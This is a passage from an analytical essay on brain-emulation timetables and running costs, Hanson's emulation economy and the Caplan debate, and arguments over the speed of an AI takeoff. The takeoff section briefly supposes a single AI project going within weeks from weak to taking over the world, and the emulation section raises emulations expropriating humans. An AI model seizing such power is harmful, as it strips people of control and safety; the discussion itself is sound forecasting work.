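Fish and mice fall between these two cases. By the time of the 2025 report, researchers had imaged entire brains of zebrafish larvae in enough detail to see synapses, and could record activity from about 80% of the brain. They had also set up a test in which a model is given ten seconds of a larva's brain activity and has to predict the activity of each neuron over the next thirty. The largest fully reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimeter out of nearly 500, and people had checked about 2% of its neurons.

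### Binder's timetable

Damon Binder, whose estimates of industrial growth appear above, worked out in 2026 how soon human emulation could follow AGI. He expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and doesn't think emulation will come before it.

His estimate starts with scanning the brain. Twenty electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years, and a human brain is 2,400 times as large. The alternative is to expand the tissue and image it with light microscopes, and this method also allows antibodies to mark the molecules at each synapse. One laboratory has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter this way in 6.5 hours.

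| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Binder's rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expanded tissue, present method | 900,000 | |
| Expanded tissue, optics 56 times faster | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The first figure is reasonably close to the 300,000 microscope-years implied by the estimate of 30,000 microscopes for a decade. Binder's timetable depends on the microscope in the last row, which does not exist yet. The fast instrument he has in mind can resolve details of about 250 nanometers, but tracing every connection requires a resolution of about 20 nanometers. If identifying enough molecules took several rounds of staining and imaging, the cost would rise in proportion.

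His supporting estimate of the space the expanded brain tissue would fill is a thousand times too large, though the mistake helps his case. He divides the brain into cubes one millimeter across and expands them 16-fold in each direction, which makes them 1.6 centimeters across, but he gives 16 centimeters.

Binder assumes that after AGI, AI could trace the neurons and plan the experiments almost for free. The remaining work takes time however many machines do it. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. The results have to be good enough to build a working mouse emulation, and each attempt would take at least two months. Scanning a person would make sense only after a mouse emulation works, because the scan destroys the brain and any molecules missed can't be measured later. The chemical preparation alone takes several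 weeks.

Together these steps take about six months if everything works the first time, though Binder thinks more than a year is more realistic. Six months is hard to believe even with a superintelligent planner. Finishing 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in two months would require 96,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. A new factory would take about half a year to build even if it is built very fast, based on the construction times in Binder's own work on industry.

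### The unsolved rules of learning

The timetable's weakest point is the model of how neurons change over hours and days. Binder considers their behavior over milliseconds and seconds fairly well understood. Over the longer periods, synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear, and these changes depend on long chains of chemical reactions inside the cell. Researchers can't watch these changes in full detail because imaging at that resolution destroys the tissue, so each sample shows the tissue at only one moment.

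An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal for a few minutes and then drift. Binder compares the result to long-term drug use, because common drugs that alter the same chemistry can change people's moods and impair their memories. The comparison seems reasonable, though the errors might also push the emulation into states that no drug produces.

The cost depends on how many measurements it takes to work out the rules by which the brain's wiring changes. Binder estimates about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, and he doesn't know which number is closer to what is needed. Most of this would be a one-time expense, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules.

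### The cost of running one emulation

Binder bases his running-cost estimate on the 2025 report's more detailed brain model, which divides each neuron into five sections. The model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. In theory, about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips could run it, but in practice it would take 400,000 to a million because the chips would spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

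Most of that computation is unnecessary. The model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but a typical neuron fires only a few times a second, so almost all updates happen when no signal has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would reduce the computation by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory would then be the limit. Storing the synapses of an emulation that can learn takes about 3.5 petabytes, which requires about 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

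Binder's central estimate is that an emulation would need hardware equivalent to 20,000 H100 chips. This assumes that the emulation could do without many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a skilled worker paid $200 an hour. The cost would have to halve about eight times to match that wage. The table gives more exact figures, and its last column assumes a halving every two and a half years.

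| Case | Cost per hour of thought | Halvings to reach $200 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips, real time | $80,000 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 20,000 chips, real time | $40,000 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 10,000 chips, real time | $20,000 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 20,000 chips, five times real time | $8,000 | 5.3 | 13 |

These dates could easily be too early, because emulation needs memory above all, and memory has improved more slowly than processing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leading supercomputer of 2024 had 42,400 times the processing power of one from 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

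Cheaper chips alone wouldn't be enough either. The electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000 over five years, as noted earlier, so powering 20,000 of them costs nearly $1,400 an hour. The hardware would have to become about seven times as energy-efficient before the electricity alone cost less than the worker. That is well within the roughly 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues think ordinary chips can still make.

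The supply of chips also limits the number of copies. Binder uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. One percent of them could run 50 emulations, and all of them could run 5,000.

### How fast an emulation could think

A brain simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, so a simulation running in real time has 100 microseconds to complete each step. In Binder's calculation, every chip has to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at five times real time leaves about nine microseconds of each step for everything else, but at ten times there isn't enough time to update the neurons. At a hundred times, the whole step lasts one microsecond, which is slightly less than the time Feng and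 colleagues report for a single hop across their supercomputer's network.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simpler neurons on about 14,000 chips, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. An emulation at Binder's top speed of five times real time would be over 300 times as fast as that simulation.

But his limit applies to only one design. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve the time per step and double the hourly price, so an hour of thought would cost about the same until network delays became the main limit. A simpler neuron model would help more. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the mouse, the simplest useful model needs about a thirteenth as much computing as the five-section one, which would reduce the 11 microseconds to less than one. With about two microseconds for the synapses and one for the network,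 the emulation could run at roughly 25 times real time. It would still need nearly as much memory and cost $40,000 an hour to run, but each hour of thought would cost only $1,600.

The network may also limit speed less than Binder assumes. Signals take time to travel through a real brain, and in Feng and colleagues' simulation the average delay is 76 steps. Their software uses this delay to send most messages before they are needed, so the chips don't have to wait for them at every step. New hardware with more memory close to each processor could raise the speed further. "A few times real time" is therefore a fair estimate for present-day data centers, but a poor estimate of the maximum possible speed.

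### The case for earlier or cheaper emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Binder puts the field's funding at tens of millions of dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. Schons thinks that emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years and a human one probably within a few decades. If a mouse emulation worked, far more money would probably follow. Emulation could then arrive before AGI if AGI took much longer than Binder expects.

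Binder agrees that spending on the scale of AI would make brain emulation arrive sooner, but he doubts that such spending will happen before AGI. He thinks smaller sums would do little to shorten the delay between AGI and brain emulation, because later AI systems would redo most of the work. He roughly calculates that an extra $100 million spent now would save about a third of a month, assuming that all research before AGI shortens the later work by at most three months. Early work could save much more if it revealed that a whole approach was mistaken.

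The case for much cheaper emulation starts from the estimate that a brain's useful work takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu use for machine workers. One H100 can do that for $2 an hour. Reproducing the brain's biology takes thousands of times more computation, so someone might train a compact neural network to imitate a full emulation, a process called distillation. Binder thinks distillation could reproduce a person's next few seconds of behavior, but he is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs and memories would develop over months. By the 2008 definition, such a copy might also be only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary but with far better training data.

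Several measurements could change these estimates substantially:

| Measurement | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Whether images of a retina and its molecules predict how it responds | Whether a scan can supply the model's settings at all |
| Number of experiments needed to find the rules of learning | A cost of $100 million or $10 billion, and much of the delay after AGI |
| Speed of a light microscope that can trace every connection | 16,000 or 900,000 microscope-years |
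| Hours of proofreading for a whole mouse brain | Whether mapping a human brain is affordable before AGI |
| Share of synapses that a brain can lose without behaving differently | 10,000 or 40,000 chips |
| How long a distilled copy stays faithful to the original | Thousands of dollars an hour or a few dollars |

Researchers could make all of these measurements in animals, years before anyone scans a human brain. The last two would first require a working emulation of an animal that can learn.

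## Arguments about an economy run by emulations

Most of the debate about what emulations would do to an economy is a response to Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, he argued that people would copy emulated workers, or "uploads", until their population exploded and wages collapsed, but he gave no growth rate. By 2012, in the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he thought the economy could double every month, every week or even faster. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he settled on one month and described the cities, firms and friendships such an economy might have.

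That number determines how many years the era lasts, how rich people with savings become, and how quickly an emulation must think for its skills to stay useful.

### The argument in steps

1. Engineers learn to run a scanned brain as software before anyone can write software of similar ability. This is a forecast about engineering, and the book takes it as a premise.
2. Anyone with a spare computer can copy the software with its skills intact. This also rests on engineering, and it is hard to dispute if the first step is true.
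3. Wages fall toward the cost of running a copy. This step is economics.
4. Factories can now produce workers as quickly as machines, so a shortage of labor no longer limits growth. This is economics too.
5. The economy doubles about once a month. Hanson supports this with the history of growth and an estimate from manufacturing.
6. The era ends after a year or two, if it follows the pattern of earlier eras. This rests on history.
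7. Emulations that think a thousand times faster than people experience that year or two as a thousand years or more. This is an engineering claim about how fast the hardware can run and what speed costs.

Hanson's 1994 example for the third step is a contract lawyer. Suppose one emulated lawyer thinks life is worth living even on a low income. Investors can lend a new copy the money for its hardware, and the copy can repay them out of its fees. Copies keep appearing until lawyers' fees fall to the lowest that this lawyer would accept, even if other lawyers would want more. By 2016, Hanson estimated that about 1,000 scanned people, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

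This is the strongest part of the argument, because it needs competition and only a few willing minds. Governments could prevent it by restricting copying everywhere, though Hanson thinks they would need intensive surveillance. The step also can't happen until emulations are cheap, since nobody would hire one to replace a lawyer at $40,000 an hour, Damon Binder's central estimate.

Human wages would fall as well, and people would have to live on what they own. If $1,000 of shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would be worth about $4 million after a year, but someone with no savings would have no such gain. For this reason Hanson advised readers in 1994 to diversify their assets, and politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology.

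### Where the one-month figure comes from

Hanson argues that an emulation economy would grow quickly mainly because factories can make labor, though stronger competition and the greater importance of computers also help. He lists the idea that it would grow quickly because emulations think quickly among the myths about growth. But his explanation doesn't by itself imply a doubling time of a month. His 2001 model of machine workers gave 18 months in its central case.

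Two other arguments support the shorter figure, and Bryan Caplan quotes both in his review of the book on Econlib. The first is that going from a 15-year doubling time to one month would be a 180-fold speed-up, similar in size to the earlier jumps between growth modes. The second is based on a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long to make, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long.

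The printer estimate, like the payback time of a single robot, leaves out most of the economy. Binder's calculation for the whole economy gives about a year with present methods and four to eight months with better ones. One month is close to the limit for his proposed solar power system, so it isn't physically impossible, but no estimate based on known production methods supports it.

Over the year or two that the era would last, monthly doublings would multiply output by between 4,000 and 17 million, but solar panels on all the world's land would allow only 8.4 doublings of energy use. To grow that much, the economy would have to get far more out of each unit of energy or expand into space. Hanson expects emulations to use much more efficient computers, but he thinks space travel would seem so slow to fast minds that few would attempt it.

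In the 1994 essay, the era of emulations ends when people build AI at a competitive cost or learn enough about the brain to redesign it. Hanson later estimated how long that would take. If AI needed three centuries at the pace before emulations, the economy would double 20 times in that period, once every 15 years. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months with the economy doubling monthly. If half of the growth came from making more emulations, the same progress in AI would take 20 doublings instead of ten.

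A common objection is that emulated researchers would finish developing AI almost at once. A million excellent researchers, each thinking a million times faster than a person, might do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that research progress tends to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the same arithmetic implies the work would still take only about eight hours. His better reply is that nobody could afford such a team at first, since it would use as much hardware as a trillion emulations running at human speed. At Binder's figure of 20,000 chips per emulation, the team would need 200 million times as many chips as Binder expects to exist at the end of 2027.

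### How fast an emulation would have to think

Hanson expects most emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, because otherwise the skills they learned when young would be out of date long before they retired. If the economy doubled every month, an emulation would have to think 1,200 times as fast as a person to fit in a century. The typical speed in the book is 1,000 times human speed, at which an emulation would experience about 83 years per doubling.

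| Doubling time of the economy | Speed needed to fit in a century | Time experienced per doubling at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,200 times | 5 months | 83 years |
| 6 months | 200 times | 2.5 years | 500 years |
| 18 months | 67 times | 7.5 years | 1,500 years |
| 20 years (about today's) | 5 times | 100 years | 20,000 years |

Binder estimates that an emulation in a present-day data center could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, an economy that doubled every month would double every five months of the emulation's own life, compared with about every twenty years for people today. The whole era would feel like five or ten years. Even at the 25 times human speed that a simpler neuron model might allow, a month would feel like only two years. Emulations would therefore have to keep up with change far faster than anything people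 have experienced, rather than live in the stable world that Hanson describes.

Hanson assumes different hardware, designed for emulation and perhaps as much as a century away. He thinks the cost of running an emulation would stay proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. In 1994, he imagined a person seven millimeters tall whose brain ran on microscopic mechanical computers, thought 260 times as fast as ours and used 16 watts. Binder's figure doesn't rule that out. But at 1,200 times human speed, each 100-microsecond step of the simulation would have to finish in 83 nanoseconds, less than a tenth of the time a message takes to make one hop in the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used. Hanson's speeds would therefore need a new kind of computer, though wages could fall and labor could multiply without one. If emulations turn out to be slow, his argument about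 growth still holds, but his account of their lives is mostly wrong.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim." In a summary on Econlib, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate.

His main reason is that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks. He argues that zoning alone might prevent such growth, and that even the most welcoming country would have other regulations, limited natural resources and a shortage of good locations. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. This last point, the weak-link argument, would be a serious objection if such a task existed.

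In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he argued, but people eventually overcame them. Cities and nations would have a strong reason to remove their obstacles, because the first to do so might dominate the world. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks," since larger and faster changes run into more of them. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if emulations arrived.

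Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of several readers who defended Hanson, asked which part of the infrastructure could never double within a year, however good technology became. Another reader argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a connected building, and that emulations' politics would also run a thousand times faster than ours. The political argument fails if emulations run at only five times human speed, because a planning dispute that takes a year today would still take more than two months.

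Caplan is right that history and a 3D printer are weak evidence for such an extreme growth rate, but his confidence is hard to justify. Binder's doubling times of 14 to 26 months with present methods are consistent with Caplan's prediction that the economy will never double in a year, but not with his prediction that the growth rate won't double, unless people choose to save little or governments block construction of the factories. Those are plausible reasons for slow growth, but nobody can be nearly certain that they will apply in every country.

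He also predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. They might, but they study economies that, unlike one run by emulations, could never manufacture workers.

Caplan and Hanson sometimes agreed on the wording of a claim but had very different numbers in mind. On Econlib, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and accepted that an emulation economy would grow "much faster" than ours, but he meant a few extra percentage points a year, while Hanson meant more than 400,000% a year.

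In the comments on Caplan's review, Bill Woolsey asked what the emulations would be producing, and for whom. Hanson answered that an economy at subsistence level mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. This explains what the factories would make, but not why their owners would keep paying for more factories. Humans would own nearly everything at first, and they might prefer to spend the income rather than reinvest it.

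Caplan's other economic criticism is that emulations would be docile slaves. Owners would copy the most obedient workers and could threaten them with pain, since an emulation can't quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly under threat of death. Hanson replied that slavery has been rare even in competitive economies, and that threats seem to work mainly for routine physical labor. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. The dispute matters a great deal for the emulations' welfare but much less for growth, because the hardware has to be paid for whether or not the emulations are slaves. Hanson notes that when wages are already close to the hardware's cost, owning a slave brings little extra profit.

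The speed of emulations also affects how safe humans would be. Hanson hopes that humans would be like today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their property because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone. Caplan objected that even a 0.5% chance of expropriation per generation of emulations would add up to about 40% in one calendar year. A 40% risk requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years per generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18%. At five times human speed, the risk would be about 0.1%. Hanson accepted that he could offer no guarantee. After their public debate in 2016, he explained in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant the chance of extermination within a year was at most 30%.

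### Whether emulation or AI comes first

Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive well before AI that can do the same work. Hanson, who had worked in AI, asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time toward human-level ability. He reported in a talk about the book that they typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to go from its starting point to human-level ability. In the book, he expected AI to be less than halfway to that level when emulations arrived.

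The survey was informal, and the forecast extends a rough impression of the past in a straight line. AI has since advanced much faster. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a leading model can choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, while nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of a worm. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in late 2026, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027. Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades. Emulations are no longer likely to come first, though they still could if AI stalled.

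In the book, Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and he later raised this to 80%. He argued that AI would improve gradually across many tasks, and that no single team would suddenly invent a general version. He thought emulations could then take back jobs from AI once both ran on the same hardware, and that the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income. Cost alone now makes that look doubtful, since Binder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

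In *AI is Acceleration*, a more recent post, Hanson writes that recent events have taught us little about the social effects of AI. He expects that once AI can replace nearly all human labor, wages will fall to the cost of running it. He mentions emulations alongside AI but doesn't say which he expects first. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, has a recording of him presenting *The Age of EM* at an event in 2026.

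Much of the growth argument applies equally to AI, since it requires only workers that can be copied. But AI would not necessarily have a human psychology, which Hanson uses to predict how emulations would live, work and organize themselves.

### Whether to promote emulation research

In 1994, Hanson argued for speeding up emulation research. Computers would keep getting cheaper during any delay, so the first emulations would start out faster and easier to copy. A later transition would therefore be more sudden, and a few early uploads would take a larger share of the jobs. The argument assumes that the price of computing will not be the last obstacle. If it is, research on scanning would not change the date of the transition much.

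In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists three possible advantages of reaching emulation before AI: people would understand emulations better, emulations would have human motives, and the change might be slower. But emulations would presumably go on to develop AI, so the world would have to get through a second transition. If going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulations carries 8%, then emulation first is safer only if it reduces the risk of the later AI transition to below 13%. Emulations might manage that if they used their extra thinking time to make AI safe, but they could also use it to build AI sooner.

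Bostrom also worried that the research might never reach emulation. Scientists would understand parts of the brain long before they could reproduce a whole one, and AI developers could use what they learned. Some critics now consider emulation research harmful for this reason. They doubt that a secret project could avoid the problem, because the work is too large for one isolated group. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning might make the problem worse, since it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it reproduce a particular human mind. The result could be a powerful AI without the human values that made emulation attractive.

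This is a good reason to be careful about research into how the brain learns. It is a weaker objection to mapping the brain's wiring, and even some of the critics think maps alone might be safe. Extra funding may also have very little effect. Binder estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and the money would be a small part of neuroscience spending.

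Supporters of emulation research hope that emulations could supply trustworthy minds during the development of superintelligence. Developers might copy people of proven character and have the copies supervise AI, or gradually make one of the copies more intelligent. They might also study an emulation as a working example of human values.

Binder thinks all of this would come too late and cost too much. He expects emulation to take about a year or more even with AGI's help. At the end of 2027, 1% of the world's chips could run 50 emulations at five times human speed. Together they would do 250 years of work in a year, as much as a research institute with 250 employees. If slightly wrong learning rules could alter a trusted person as drugs do, making that person much more intelligent might alter them far more. Binder adds that researchers can already inspect the inside of an AI model more easily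 than a brain, and can learn about human values by asking living people.

He sees one situation in which earlier research might matter. Governments might agree to stop developing AI beyond a certain level, and emulations might arrive before the agreement collapsed. If h is the chance of collapse each month, T the months needed to build emulations and Δ the months saved by earlier research, the chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

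h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h equals 1/T, so that the agreement lasts on average as long as the work takes. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, Binder's estimate of the time $100 million would save, the chance is at most 0.9%. He reduces it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. He then gives a 1% chance that the world makes such an agreement and emulations are useful, and assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

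The 1% and the ten points are guesses, and someone who thought an agreement was ten times as likely would get a result ten times as large. Spending less could also change the result. Binder thinks $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, which would make each dollar five times as effective, and he allows that the smaller investment might be worthwhile.

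## Arguments about the speed of a transition to superintelligence

An AI that could do everything AI researchers do might soon do it much better than any person. Writers usually call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and their estimates of its length range from hours to decades. Emulations could in principle also become superintelligent by redesigning themselves, but nearly all the debate is about AI.

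### What Good and Bostrom left unmeasured

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

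The argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how fast, because it leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but never become more than about 21% better than the first. If every improvement is 10%, the 49th successor is over a hundred times better than the first machine. Reaching it takes about four years if each design takes a month, and about half a century if each takes a year.

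Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calls the missing quantity the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* turned the same idea into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does most of the research, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

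*Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, lists his three types of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The formula is compatible with all three because it has no unit of intelligence and no figure for the difficulty. For software, estimates of r, the returns to research, fill part of that gap. An r of one means constant difficulty, and the published estimates for AI range from below one to above it.

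Bostrom suggested that AI might be easy to improve because of spare computing power, or because it could quickly absorb everything people have written. *Superintelligence 6* calls this argument weak, since both are one-off gains that developers have probably already used up. The case for a fast takeoff then depends on an enormous rise in effort, first from people who notice a promising project and later from the AI itself. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so much of the rise in human effort has already happened without a takeoff, though a rise in the AI's own effort remains possible.

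### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Both thought machines might change the world quickly. Hanson expected the change to spread across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought it could begin in a single project that would soon overtake everyone else. They also disagreed about what counts as evidence.

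Hanson wanted to reason from past events. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to build better tools, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever seen so far ahead, and the team's tools helped it make better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

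Hanson's best argument is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team that keeps its work secret misses most of them. He also pointed out that farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest changes in the history of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated every other. He thought the main reason was that information now leaks more easily.

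Yudkowsky answered that farmers and factory owners all had the same kind of brain. Engelbart's tools made people more productive, but they didn't improve the minds designing them. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the mind doing the designing. He called this "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He preferred to compare AI with the appearance of human brains, which are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains. That difference was enough for humans to take over the planet.

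This is a good reason to think that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. But it also supports Hanson to some extent, since much of what humans can do comes from learning other people's discoveries, and a person raised alone without them would not take over anything.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff at a comfortable pace would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. If returns were slightly better, progress would race ahead, and if they were slightly worse, it would stall. One reader objected that without numbers he couldn't accept that a takeoff might take a day but not six months. Another thought that an AI might not take off until it could rewrite an AI textbook, and that this might give people years or decades of warning.

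The model of software progress described earlier supports the readers' view. If the first doubling of software quality takes a year, the next several take years in total over a wide range of returns. At r = 2, ten doublings would take about three months only if the first took a month. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff depends at least as much on how quickly AI researchers work at the start as on how returns change afterward.

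Hanson's study of growth led him to expect an economy that doubles in weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolution, which fits how widely he expects the change to spread but not how fast. In an Overcoming Bias post written after the growth study, he accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up economic growth. He found it implausible, however, that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could build a machine that goes, within weeks, from losing to a single human to taking over the world. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), such a takeoff starts when a small team finds one big innovation in the design of its software.

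### How the two views have held up

AI development since 2008 mostly supports Hanson's view of how innovations spread. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its competitors built on it. Several companies, none of them a small team with tiny resources, now have models of similar ability, and progress has come from many improvements in software, data and chips. According to 80,000 Hours, few people still think a takeoff could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

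Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to the truth about how AI would work. In 2008, Hanson praised Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. General learning methods have since produced single systems that can write software, solve mathematical problems and do part of the work of AI research. Brain emulation, which Hanson expected to come first, is still far away. The leading AI companies also employ a small share of the workforce, and 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI.

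None of this settles whether one project could pull ahead once AI does all its research, because no AI has yet done all of a project's research. 80,000 Hours thinks a single company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of the scientific community. Hanson's objection about tiny resources doesn't apply to a company that already owns a large share of the world's AI chips, but his points about leaks and trade still apply.

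### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one, so someone usually builds it first. He concluded that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have one that is nearly as good, and it will already be transforming the economy.

He also proposed a test that anyone could apply, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. That means four years of growth averaging 19% a year before a year of 100% growth. Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than any past growth of the world economy.

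*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, human output is also assumed to grow by 3% a year, and AI output to either triple or quadruple every year.

| Year | Growth if AI output triples | Growth if AI output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | 6% | 4% |
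| Three years before | 10% | 5% |
| Two years before | 23% | 12% |
| One year before | 52% | 36% |
| First one-year doubling | 100% | 100% |
| Total increase over the four earlier years | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

The economy passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second. The two would feel much alike to anyone living through them, because in both, growth is still 10% or less three years before output doubles in a single year. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power of leading AI companies has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. These figures are close enough to the boundary that the economy could pass or fail the test, though they don't measure the value of the work AI does.

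AI Impacts found two apparent precedents for failing the test. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled within 4,000 years before. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Both cases come from the early history of farming, and the figures for that period are too poor to prove much, but they mean that Christiano's side can't appeal to a historical rule.

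A more serious problem is that output may lag behind capability. Companies need time to adopt a new technology, and their output can even fall for a while as they retrain staff and reorganize. An AI developer could spend three years going from somewhat useful AI researchers to superintelligence while selling too little of their work to affect GDP. The world would then fail the test, although the developer's staff would have seen gradual progress. The world could also pass the test despite a sudden jump in capability, if robots doubled world output in four years and the software then improved enormously in a few weeks.

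Power can also shift before economic growth speeds up. European states controlled most of the Americas and the main ocean trade routes by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who waits to see a takeoff in GDP data might therefore be too late to influence it.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by what AI could do instead of what companies use it for. It defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure is closer to what matters for safety, but nobody publishes the percentage of tasks AI could automate, so observers could disagree about when a takeoff began.

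### Research first, factories later

Forethought gives several reasons why AI research would accelerate before physical production. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy. People have recorded much of it in documents and code that developers can use to train AI, while data about physical work are expensive to collect. AI researchers also work entirely on computers, so they don't have to deal with worn parts or late deliveries.

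Technological progress as a whole might speed up before physical production starts to grow rapidly. 80,000 Hours estimates that there are about ten million scientists, so adding several hundred million AI workers of similar ability would make the scientific workforce tens of times larger. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

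This sequence makes some of the disagreement about takeoff less important. 80,000 Hours divides the people who have thought most about takeoff into two camps. Those who expect a fast one, many of them mathematicians, philosophers and physicists, think AI research will speed itself up and produce an intelligence explosion in three to twelve months. Those who expect a slower one, often economists, think chips and robots matter more and that the acceleration will take five to twenty years. Both camps could be right about the part they study if software improves rapidly for a year and output takes a decade to catch up.

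### AI 2027 and AI 2040

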